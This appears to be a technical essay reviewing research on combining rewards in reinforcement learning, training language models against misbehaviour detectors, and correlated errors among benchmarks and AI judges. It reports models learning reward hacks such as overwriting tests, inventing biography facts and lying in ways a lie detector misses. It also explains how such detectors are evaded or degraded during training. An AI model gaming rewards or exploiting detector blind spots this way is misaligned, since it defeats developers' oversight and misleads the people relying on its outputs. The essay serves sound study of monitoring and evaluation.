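Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, shows how this happens. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets a total reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

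Suppose a judge's honesty scores for four answers range from 0.4 to 0.6, while a style checker gives either 0 or 1. The developer adds the two scores with equal weights.

| Answer | Honesty | Style | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage with separate scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.78 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | +1.18 | +1.41 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −1.18 | −1.41 |
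| 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | +0.78 | 0 |

Training on the plain sum discourages the honest answer with poor style and encourages the less honest one with good style. The two scores are uncorrelated here, so the correlation between each score and the total equals that score's standard deviation divided by the total's. The correlation is 0.98 for style and 0.20 for honesty, so the equally weighted sum mostly rewards style.

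The last column shows the effect of putting both scores on the same scale before adding them. Answers 1 and 4 now tie, as equal weights would suggest. GDPO, a 2026 method by Liu and colleagues, does this by normalising each reward within the group, then adds the results and normalises again. However, this can magnify noise. If an honesty judge gives four answers 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the last one gets an honesty advantage of 1.73, even if the difference means nothing.

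Putting rewards on the same scale doesn't ensure that a model will improve on all of them. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems. They gave it separate rewards of up to 1 for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length, and added them with equal weights. Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted, wrong answers, which earn 2 out of 3, while a correct answer that is too long and badly formatted earns 1.

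All three rewards measured what they were meant to measure, so Yuan and colleagues attribute the failure to adding them together. Format and length are easier to learn than mathematics, and they improved first. The model then had trouble recovering. Under GRPO, the model can learn from the accuracy reward only if a group contains both correct and incorrect answers. Yuan and colleagues used groups of eight. If all problems were equally hard, the share of groups with no correct answer would rise from 9% to 47% as accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

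Giving more weight to a neglected property can have unpredictable results. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that trained language models to write formal descriptions of workflows. When correct syntax received 60% of the total weight, the syntax score was 0.662, compared with 0.926 under another reward design. The model had settled into a narrow range of outputs that mostly broke the rules. The failure was complete in a Llama model, while a Qwen model partly responded to the weights. The paper's proposed explanation is that the uneven weights made the reward less informative, but the difference between the two models suggests that the choice of model also matters.

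### Changing the weights during training

Yuan and colleagues propose AMRP, a method that adjusts the reward weights during training. A reward gets more weight if its average is below that of the other rewards, if it varies a lot relative to its average, or if it has stopped improving. AMRP computes a factor for each of these conditions, multiplies them, and rescales the weights so that they average 1.

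Suppose average accuracy is 0.1, format and length both average 0.95, each reward is either 0 or 1, and none of these averages is changing. Yuan and colleagues' default settings then give accuracy a weight of 2.87 and the other two 0.07 each. A short, well-formatted, wrong answer earns 0.13, while a correct answer that fails on both format and length earns 2.87.

They tested the trained models on three sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average scores out of 100. All the trained models in it used GRPO except the one labelled GDPO.

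| Training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Fixed weights, accuracy doubled | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| GDPO, equal fixed weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 74.9 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Training with equal fixed weights made the model much worse at mathematics. GDPO recovered most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that differences in scale caused a large part of the problem. Of the methods in the table, only AMRP made the model more accurate than before training.

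AMRP does worse than all three fixed-weight methods on the mean of the three scores. Yuan and colleagues describe it as the best trade-off, which is reasonable if accuracy matters most. A developer who chose a model by the mean would instead pick the one with doubled weight on accuracy, which gets 46% of the problems right, while one who chose by the minimum would pick AMRP. If an aggregation rule hides a failure during training, selecting a model by the same rule can hide it again.

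This failure did not occur in every model. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base started with an accuracy of only 8.5%, which rose to 15.9% after training with equal fixed weights and to 18.6% with AMRP. Yuan and colleagues also tried combining AMRP with a permanent preference for accuracy and concluded that the two complement each other. Their figures don't support this, because average accuracy was 60.2% with the preference and 60.7% without it.

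In a second task, the models answered questions from supplied passages and earned rewards for correctness and for good citations. With equal fixed weights, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 37.4 for correctness and 81.0 for citations. AMRP raised these scores to 65.7 and 85.4. Qwen3-4B-Instruct also improved on both. Better weights can raise two scores at once when the fixed weights have left the model behaving poorly, so a low score on one property doesn't prove that it conflicts with the others.

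The weights mattered much less in open-ended conversation, where the rewards were scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence from a single reward model. These scores are highly correlated, so the choice of weights has little effect, and AMRP raised their average only from 78.9 to 79.5 for Qwen and from 81.0 to 81.6 for Llama. Scores from one reward model may also share most of their errors. Yuan and colleagues used the same reward model to evaluate the result, so the experiment can't show whether the conversations improved or the models had learned to exploit those errors.

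Developers can also combine rewards by using constraints. Yuan and colleagues cite Moskovitz and colleagues, who applied constrained optimisation to RLHF in 2023 to limit overoptimisation. The developer sets a target level for a reward instead of maximising it. The algorithm raises that reward's weight while the model is below the target and lowers it once the model gets there. In the mathematics task, a developer could require 90% compliance with format and length and otherwise reward only accuracy. Short, wrong answers would get no extra reward once the model met both requirements.

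A constraint can also cap a reward model's score so that training stops raising it before target quality begins to fall. A developer without a gold model would need some other held-out measure of quality to find the right cap.

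## Experiments that train models against misbehaviour detectors

A reward model rewards good answers during training, and a developer can add a misbehaviour detector to penalise bad ones. The developer hopes that the model will stop misbehaving, but it can get just as much reward by misbehaving in ways the detector misses. To tell which has happened, researchers study kinds of misbehaviour that they can recognise without the detector, such as false statements about a document the researchers wrote.

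### Three tasks with known loopholes

Wong and colleagues built three tasks in which Qwen3-4B learns to reward hack without any prompt or earlier training that encourages it.

| Task | What earns reward | Reward hack |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Passing the tests for a programming problem | Replacing the tests |
| Medical chat | Agreeing with a physician's answer, or half as much for agreeing with a patient who is wrong | Endorsing the patient's mistake |
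| Biography | The number of facts (with double weight), the share that are correct, and the quality of the writing | Inventing facts |

They trained the model with GRPO, had it answer without written reasoning, and ran each experiment ten times with the training data in a different order each time. The repetitions matter because the same set-up can lead to reward hacking in some runs and not in others.

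The experiments used two kinds of detector. The judge was a much larger language model, Qwen3 235B, whose instructions described reward hacking in general but didn't mention the loophole. The probe read the activations of the model in training and had been trained on unrelated data to recognise deception. In the coding task, the model lost 3 points when the detector flagged an answer, as many as it earned for passing the tests. Before training, the judge classified 86% of a sample of coding answers correctly, and the probe 76%.

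Neither the judge nor the probe helped much. The model ended up reward hacking in all ten coding runs without a detector and in most runs with one. Models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did far worse than models trained on a version of the task without the loophole.

### Random and systematic errors

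To test whether low accuracy explained these results, Wong and colleagues made artificial detectors by randomly reversing some of the true labels, so that 90%, 70% or 50% were correct. The 90% and 70% versions matched or beat real detectors of equal or higher accuracy, both at preventing reward hacking and at improving the model's coding.

The reason is how the detector's errors are distributed. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hacked answers. If its misses are random, every hacked answer has a 90% chance of a penalty, whatever it contains, so training can't teach the model to evade the detector by writing a different kind. If the misses are systematic, the same detector might always catch nine kinds of hacked answer and never catch a tenth. The tenth kind then earns full reward, training makes it more common, and the share of hacked answers that the detector catches falls from 90% towards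 zero. A test before training would give the same accuracy in both cases.

With random errors, the model's best choice depends only on the average reward for hacking and for an honest attempt. In the coding task, an answer earns 0.5 if the code compiles and another 3 if it passes the tests. If the detector's accuracy is a and the model solves a share s of the problems it attempts honestly, the average rewards are

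hacking: 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

The model solved about 35% of problems when hacking usually took over. Wong and colleagues calculate that, at this solve rate, hacking earns a reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt 1.25 if the detector is 90% accurate. If the detector is 70% accurate, hacking earns 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65. An honest attempt earns more when the solve rate s is greater than 2(1 − a), where a is the detector's accuracy. This threshold is 20% for the first detector and 60% for the second. A detector with random errors can therefore still fail to deter hacking, but training doesn't make it less accurate.

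An experiment on lying gives an idea of how much a model can gain from systematic errors. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used language models to help write about 65,000 examples. Each contains background information, a question about it, a true answer and a false one. They used 5% of the examples to train a lie detector, a simple probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

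They then simulated human raters who prefer a lie unless the detector exposes it. A true answer is worth 1, a lie that the detector misses is worth 2, and a lie that it flags is worth −1. These values set the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another. For example, a rater prefers an undetected lie to the truth with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or 73%. For a flagged lie, the same formula gives 12%, although the paper reports 5%. They trained a reward model on these preferences, then used GRPO to train the language model to score well on it.

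If the detector caught a share t of all lies at random, the average lie would be worth 2 − 3t. That is less than the 1 a truthful answer is worth whenever t is above one-third, so even a poor detector should be enough to make the model honest. With a detector that caught 57% of lies, the average lie would be worth 0.29. Yet the model trained with that detector lied in 93% of its answers, apparently because it had learned which lies the detector missed.

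### How accurate a lie detector has to be

When the detector caught 95% of lies, 8% of the trained model's answers were lies, compared with 22% for the original Llama model. The change from honesty to lying was abrupt. Cundy and Gleave report that more than 85% of answers were lies when the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies, although an appendix gives a threshold nearer 60%. Both thresholds are well above the one-third catch rate that would be enough for honesty if the detector's errors were random.

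Another experiment used a reward model that learned from the exact values instead of the raters' choices. This reward model distinguished undetected lies from detected ones more easily, and the language model became honest only when the detector caught more than about 75% of lies. A more efficient training process may therefore need a detector that catches more lies.

The lying rates of 8% and 93% each come from 100 answers. Cundy and Gleave used GPT-4o to identify lies, and its labels matched human labels 91% of the time. The difference between the two rates is far too large to be measurement error, but the exact 8% figure is uncertain.

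A higher catch rate also means more false alarms. The detector caught about 68% of lies when it wrongly flagged 0.1% of true answers, and about 91% when it wrongly flagged 1%. Catching more than 99% meant flagging over 10% of true answers. In the main experiments, a careful rater checks every flagged answer, so false alarms only take up the rater's time. Cundy and Gleave also tried penalising flagged answers without a check, which would save 48,600 checks in a typical case. The models were mostly honest when the detector caught 80 to 90% of lies, but in preliminary results, lying increased again above 90%. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the penalties for true answers gave the model extra information about the detector.

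The weight of the KL penalty made a large difference when the detector caught only about 70% of lies. At weights below 0.05, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed, and lying fell towards zero as the weight increased. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the weight mattered much less. The penalty works here only because the starting model rarely lied. It does not distinguish lies from honest answers, so it would be just as effective at preserving dishonesty in a model that began with it. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that strong KL penalties are practical for the most advanced models, since developers use increasingly low weights when they train models to reason.

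The training algorithm also mattered. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, so the model never produces its own answers during training. With DPO, fewer than 25% of answers were lies at realistic detector accuracies, and changing the KL weight had no significant effect. Cundy and Gleave think this is because the model can't try different lies and see which ones earn a high reward. The same limitation tends to make DPO less effective than methods such as GRPO at improving a model's performance, so few developers would choose it just to reduce lying.

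### How strongly to apply a detector

Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the threshold for a flag and how a flag affected training. They measured the detector's influence by dividing the average penalty in the first 20 training steps by the average reward from everything else. The larger this ratio, the less often the model ended up reward hacking (r = −0.65). Small or infrequent penalties did nothing to stop it. In those runs, the model didn't need to evade the detector, because hacking earned enough reward even with the occasional penalty.

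Stronger penalties degraded the probes more. Wong and colleagues measured this by running the probe on the same answers twice, once with the trained model's activations and once with the starting model's. The difference, which they call *representation drift*, is negative if the trained model's activations get a lower score for the same text. The more the probe dominated the reward, the more negative the drift tended to be, although the relationship was weak (r = −0.24). When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs collapsed, with the model solving less than half as many problems as before training.

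A probe can become worse at detecting misbehaviour even if the model never misbehaves during training. In one run with a low threshold, the probe initially flagged about 60% of answers, all of them false alarms because no reward hacking occurred at any point in the run. By the end of training it flagged almost nothing, but the share it caught of a separate set of hacked answers had fallen from 89% to 48%. A developer who looked only at the model's behaviour would consider this run a success, and might then rely on a probe that missed about half of the hacks in that set.

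Another option is *screening*, which removes flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. Screening with probes completely prevented representation drift, but the model still learned to reward hack. Screening with judges had no benefit. Even when Wong and colleagues screened with the true labels, four of the ten runs ended in reward hacking, because the labels covered only successful hacks. Unsuccessful attempts stayed in the training data, and nothing in the reward discouraged them.

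### Changes that reduced reward hacking

Training on easier problems helped both with and without a detector. Without a detector, every run on the standard coding problems, which the model initially solved about 20% of the time, ended in reward hacking. On an easier set, which it initially solved 49% of the time, only 60% of runs did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training on the easier set made little difference, so the easier problems did not simply delay hacking.

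One likely reason is that GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. Suppose all 16 answers to a problem compile, one of them hacks the tests, and three solve the problem honestly. The hacked answer's advantage is 1.73. If seven answers solve the problem honestly, its advantage falls to 1, because half the answers now earn high rewards. GRPO therefore reinforces early hacks less strongly on easier problems, and it reinforces honest solutions more often.

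Training with more capable judges also worked better, although the judges' accuracy before training did not predict this. GLM 5.1 was correct on 85% of the sample answers, almost the same as Qwen3 235B. But models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before scoring made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training and GLM 5.1 less accurate.

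Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on hacked answers from three earlier runs of the coding task. The probe suppressed reward hacking when they repeated those runs and in seven new ones. Representations didn't drift in the repeated runs, but in the new ones the drift averaged −0.32, similar to the −0.24 with the original probe. Even training the probe on data from the same task didn't make it robust when the order of the training examples changed.

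For the other two tasks, they combined a lower threshold and easier problems with either a more capable judge or screening by the probe. In medical chat, both combinations reduced reward hacking by more than 22 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the loophole. The probe reduced performance by 1.2 points, and the judge did not affect it. In the biography task, the improved judge reduced reward hacking by 86 points, but the improved probe, which caught 30% of the hacks that emerged in training, reduced it by only 9.

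The biography scores, each out of 1, also show why the aggregation rule matters when a developer checks the result.

| Model | Detail | Correctness | Quality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Trained without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 1.40 |
| No detector | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 1.46 |
| Original judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 1.35 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.27 |

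A developer who compared these models by the sum would choose the one that invents most of its facts. Ranking them by the minimum would put the model trained without the loophole first and the one with the improved judge second. The improved judge prevented the hack but didn't raise correctness to the 0.49 that the model trained without the loophole reached. Wong and colleagues conclude that detectors can't replace a well-designed task.

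### Detectors that are evaded and detectors that are degraded

The spillover that Wong and colleagues measured between judges comes from three of the coding runs in which Qwen3 235B was the judge.

| Judge | Loss of accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B (used in training) | 43% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% | 19 to 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33% | 14 to 51% |
| GLM 5.1 | 30% | 12 to 48% |

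The held-out judges come from three different companies, yet they lost at least two-thirds as much accuracy as the judge used in training. The intervals are too wide to rank them. All four judges had the same instructions, which may have given them shared weaknesses. Wong and colleagues suggest that better instructions or stronger judges might have reduced the spillover.

A loss of accuracy can mean two different things. A detector is *evaded* if bad answers now get scores below the threshold that the developer set before training. It is *degraded* if it has become worse at telling bad answers from good ones. The second can be measured by *d-prime* (d′), a quantity from signal detection theory:

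d′ = (average score of bad answers − average score of good answers) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is calculated within each group. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the probability that a random bad answer scores higher than a random good one is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A d′ of 0 gives 50%, which is no better than guessing, and a d′ of 3 gives 98%.

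In the following example, a detector's suspicion scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group, and the developer set the threshold at 0.6 before training.

| Detector | Average for bad answers | Average for good answers | d′ | Bad answers flagged | Good answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.7 | 0.4 | 3 | 84% | 2% |
| Evaded only | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3 | 2% | 0% |
| Degraded only | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 84% | 50% |
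| Evaded and degraded | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 2% | 2% |

A detector that has been evaded but not degraded is still useful. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.3, it catches 84% of bad answers again and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. No threshold gives results this good with a degraded detector. Cundy and Gleave found something close to pure evasion. Almost all the answers from their most dishonest model scored below the threshold, but many still scored well above true answers. A lower threshold would have caught those answers but raised more false alarms.

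### Spillover between judges and probes

A 2026 experiment with Qwen3-8B tested whether a probe is a safer check than a second judge on a model trained against a judge. Two judges may share weaknesses because both read text in much the same way, while a probe works differently. The experiment used a coding task that the model could pass by writing code that gave the expected answer to a single visible test.

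In each run, the researchers trained the model against one of six detectors and measured the change in all six. Four of the detectors were versions of two judges, one weaker and one stronger. Each judge had a version that read only the model's answer and a version that also read its chain of thought. The other two detectors were probes, which read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new answers. Any loss of probe accuracy therefore had to come from changes in the text, not from drift in the trained model's representations.

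Most detectors became slightly worse even when the researchers trained the model without any penalty, because its answers changed as it learned to hack. After subtracting this effect, they found that training against the weaker judge degraded the probes, and that training against a probe degraded all the judges, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe. The error bars were wide, and the researchers had little confidence in that last comparison. They said they couldn't have predicted whether training against one kind of detector would make the other kind better or worse.

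Training against the stronger judge had the opposite effect. The model rarely evaded it, and most of the other detectors became better at separating hacks from honest answers. This agrees with Wong and colleagues' finding that more capable judges lose less accuracy in training. It also creates a dilemma for a developer with one excellent detector and several mediocre ones. Training against the best detector seems to keep the others accurate, but leaves only those weaker detectors to check the result. The developer could instead save the best detector for checking, but GLM 5.1 lost 30% of its accuracy when it was held out in this way.

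Weaker detectors may add little protection if the strong one fails. In the few cases where the stronger judge's suspicion scores for hacked answers fell, the weaker judge's scores fell by at least as much. The drops in the stronger judge's scores were very small, so this pattern may not hold for larger ones.

In one run that trained a model against the weaker judge, the stronger judge that read both the reasoning and the answer still rated hacked answers as suspicious, but it rated honest answers as much more suspicious than before. Its d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, which reduced the probability of ranking a hack above an honest answer from 99.6% to 81%. A developer who only counted the hacks it flagged would have missed this decline. Other detectors could no longer distinguish hacks from honest answers, with a d′ of about 0.

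Across all the runs, models seemed more likely to evade held-out detectors than to degrade them. If that is right, a developer can recover some of the detectors' value by setting a new threshold after training, provided they have enough labelled answers from the trained model. The losses also tended to build up gradually, so checking held-out detectors several times during a run could reveal a problem early, though repeated checks would make the detectors less independent.

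These findings come from a few dozen runs with one model and one task. The effect sizes are therefore less reliable than the general result that a judge and a probe can lose accuracy together.

### From known loopholes to unknown misconduct

The researchers knew in advance what the model would do wrong. This let them label every answer, measure d′ and notice when a detector failed. It also helped them build the detectors, since Wong and colleagues set their judges' thresholds on labelled answers that included hacks from earlier runs. A developer worried about an unknown form of misconduct has no such labels. So although the experiments show that a detector can fail, their successes don't show that it would work on misconduct nobody has anticipated.

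Most of this evidence also concerns one detector at a time, so it provides little information about how hard it would be for a model to satisfy several at once. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, monitoring both reasoning and outputs prevented the models tested in 2025 from reasoning about malicious tasks undetected. This result supports combining detectors that have different inputs, but it doesn't show how well a held-out third detector would perform.

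It is also unclear how the results would change with larger models. Cundy and Gleave trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend in lying as size increased, although all three were mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90% of lies. Their detectors improved with model size. The probability that the detector ranked a lie above a true answer rose from 98.1% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 99.5% for a 70-billion-parameter model, which they tested without further training. But they also expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses, so the catch rate required for honesty may rise too, and nobody has yet measured whether it rises faster than detectors improve.

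## Measured correlations among benchmarks and judges

The detector experiments measured how far metrics lose accuracy together during training. There is much more evidence about metrics that nobody has optimised against yet. Researchers have scored dozens of released models on the same benchmarks and asked panels of judges to label the same items, so they can calculate correlations directly.

Scores for released models show whether two benchmarks rank the models similarly, which matters to a developer choosing among models or checkpoints. If the developer is instead choosing among responses or trying to catch bad ones, it matters whether two judges are wrong about the same cases, which can be checked with labels on individual items.

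A developer can't infer how similarly two judges rank models from how many mistakes they share, or vice versa. Suppose two judges each misjudge 20% of answers, at random and independently. In a model's average over 500 answers, these mistakes nearly cancel, leaving a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so the judges will rank clearly different models in the same order. Two other judges might share almost all their mistakes and still rank two similar checkpoints differently, because that ranking depends on the few answers on which the judges differ.

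Comparisons across models usually use scores rather than errors, because nobody knows each model's target quality. But researchers can calculate errors on individual items if they have labels they trust.

### Benchmarks that follow general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how much safety benchmarks measure beyond a model's general ability. They standardized the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, so that each test had mean 0 and variance 1. As each model's capability score, they used the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most between models. It accounted for 71% of the variation.

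Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. A rank correlation of 1 means the two measures put the models in the same order, and −1 means the orders are opposite. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
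| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks in the prompt | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
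| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. A more capable model would tend to score higher on ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench even if nobody had worked on its safety, so bundling them doesn't provide three independent checks. Given their correlations with capability, ETHICS and TruthfulQA must have a rank correlation of at least a third with each other. If they had nothing in common except capability, the correlation would be about two-thirds.

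Whether this correlation counts as a shared error depends on the quality the developer wants to measure. ETHICS tests whether a model can tell right from wrong, but a model can know that an action is wrong and still take it. If a model becomes more knowledgeable but no better behaved, ETHICS and TruthfulQA would mislead a developer who wants to know how it will behave, and both would mislead in the same direction. The correlation is harmless if the developer wants to measure knowledge.

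Averaging benchmarks that correlate with capability in opposite directions can hide changes in both. As models become more capable, TruthfulQA scores tend to rise and WMDP scores tend to fall, so their mean may barely change even as the models become more truthful and more dangerous.

A metric's correlations can depend as much on its formula as on the property it is supposed to measure. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways and found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.20 with root-mean-square calibration error and 0.96 with the Brier score. The Brier score adds a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. In a simplified version, a perfectly calibrated model gets a penalty of 0.09 if it is always 90% confident and right 90% of the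 time, but 0.24 if it is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time.

Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that assigned random scores would have a correlation of about zero. The models they studied ranged from half a billion to more than a hundred billion parameters, and all date from 2024 or earlier. Checkpoints from a single training run differ far less in capability, so the same benchmarks could have quite different correlations across those checkpoints.

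### Correlations among the remaining benchmarks

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) reused these scores in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* to measure how nine of the safety benchmarks correlate with one another. The nine were MACHIAVELLI, Sycophancy, three tests of bias, three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's refusals) and root-mean-square calibration error. Many of the rank correlations were very low, but the three jailbreak tests clearly agreed, so Eshuijs and colleagues averaged them into one score.

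Scores on the three jailbreak tests have an obvious common cause, since the tests all use harmful requests from HarmBench and differ in the method of attack. One uses human-written prompts, another has a language model refine its prompts, and the third adds a string of characters found by automatic search. A model that refuses a request under one attack may do so because it refuses that kind of request generally.

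The low correlations among the other benchmarks are weak evidence that safety benchmarks are independent. Eshuijs and colleagues chose these nine because their scores didn't simply rise with capability, which removes the most likely reason for safety benchmarks to agree. Also, with only 26 models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation between about −0.39 and 0.39 in 95% of samples, so the data can't distinguish no relationship from a modest one.

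Using both a bias test and a jailbreak test covers more of a model's behaviour, but it doesn't correct either test's errors, even if their scores really are uncorrelated.

### Cases that judges get wrong together

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured errors directly by giving 1,000 items to nine judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven model families. Each item contained two sentences, and the judge had to decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most often chosen by 100 human annotators. The judges were wrong on 28 to 36% of items.

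The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula for the effective number of metrics applies here because the share of judges who are wrong on an item is an average of nine numbers, each 0 or 1:

J_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

All nine judges were right on 290 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their error rates were the same but their errors were independent, all nine would be right on about 29 items in 1,000 and all nine would be wrong on about one item in 25,000.

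A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that the vote would have been right 94% of the time if the judges' errors had been independent. In another test, closer to the work of a safety judge, the judges chose the better of two answers from RewardBench, a set of answer pairs for testing reward models. The effective number was 1.99, and the majority was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. Without correct labels, however, a developer would not know which judge was best, so the vote may still be the safer choice.

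More elaborate aggregation rules did little better than a majority vote. Kohli tried weighting each judge by its accuracy, and also tried a standard method that estimates annotators' error rates without correct labels. These two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the estimate for independent judges. Weights based on the error correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on one of the other datasets.

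The nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the original items, and 29 of those labels (about one in eleven) were wrong. Kohli puts that rate at about one in 5,000 for independent judges. When the judges disagreed, the majority was wrong 37% of the time, so disagreement was a useful warning of error.

Some of the shared errors may come from the labels. In 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, no label had the support of half the annotators. Noise in the human labels makes the judges' errors look more correlated than they are, as noise in an anchor does. This can't explain most of the result, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

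### Choosing judges by developer, prompt or ability

Using judges from different developers helped only slightly. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for other pairs. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the effective number of judges was 1.93, below the average of 2.09 for panels of seven. The more accurate judges tended to get the same hard items wrong.

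Measuring the correlations was more useful. The average panel of five had an effective number of 1.96, but the best five reached 2.17, almost as high as the figure for all nine. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest correlation of any pair, at 0.16.

Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels and making the judges' answers more random had almost no effect on the average correlation. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised it to 0.456. But Kohli made each change for all nine judges at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether giving each judge different instructions would make their errors less alike.

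Other studies also found that models tend to make the same errors. Kohli cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who studied more than 350 language models and found that, on some benchmarks, two models that both answered incorrectly chose the same answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Many of these options were plausible, so the models shared a misconception as well as a lack of knowledge.

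Kim and colleagues also found stronger correlations between more accurate models and between models from the same provider. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using language models to write, defend and test software, cites a similar finding by Goel and colleagues (2025) that errors correlate more as models become more capable. The most capable panel of judges may therefore be the least varied, but it can still make fewer mistakes in total than a weaker panel.

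Combining models helps in some settings. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three versions of a program reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment, combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models failed independently.

Correlations between judges of very different ability can also mislead. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) gives the highest possible correlation between the errors of two models when one is right on a share p of items and the other on a smaller share q:

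maximum correlation = √(q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)))

If one judge is right 95% of the time and another 70%, the correlation between them can be at most 0.35. At that value, the weaker judge is wrong on every item the stronger one gets wrong, so it can't correct any of those mistakes. A developer who considered 0.35 a low correlation would wrongly conclude that it could. Kohli's judges had similar accuracies, so the maximum was at least 0.84 for every pair.

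### The chance that every judge fails

A developer who uses several detectors to catch a dangerous answer most needs to know how often all of them will miss it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that correlations between pairs can't determine this rate when there are three or more detectors. The proof uses a simple example, applied here to judges A, B and C, in which four kinds of case are equally common.

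| Kind of case | Wrong judges in panel 1 | Wrong judges in panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both panels, each judge is wrong half of the time, and any two judges are wrong together a quarter of the time. Every pairwise correlation is therefore 0. But the judges in panel 1 are never all wrong at the same time, while those in panel 2 are all wrong a quarter of the time.

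When every answer is bad, which panel misses fewer depends on the aggregation rule. If the developer rejects any answer that at least one judge flags, panel 1 misses none and panel 2 misses 25%. If the developer follows the majority, panel 1 misses 75% and panel 2 still misses 25%.

The same thing happens with more accurate detectors. Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of bad answers, and their misses have a pairwise correlation of 0.3. Each pair shares misses on 3.7% of bad answers. All three can miss anywhere from 0 to 3.7% together, and a majority can miss anywhere from 3.7% to 11.1%, so a majority vote can do worse than a single detector.

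These measures can differ widely in practice. In a test on Colombian law, 15 models all failed on the same 1.6% of questions. Their majority vote was wrong on 15.7%, compared with 9.5% for the best single model.

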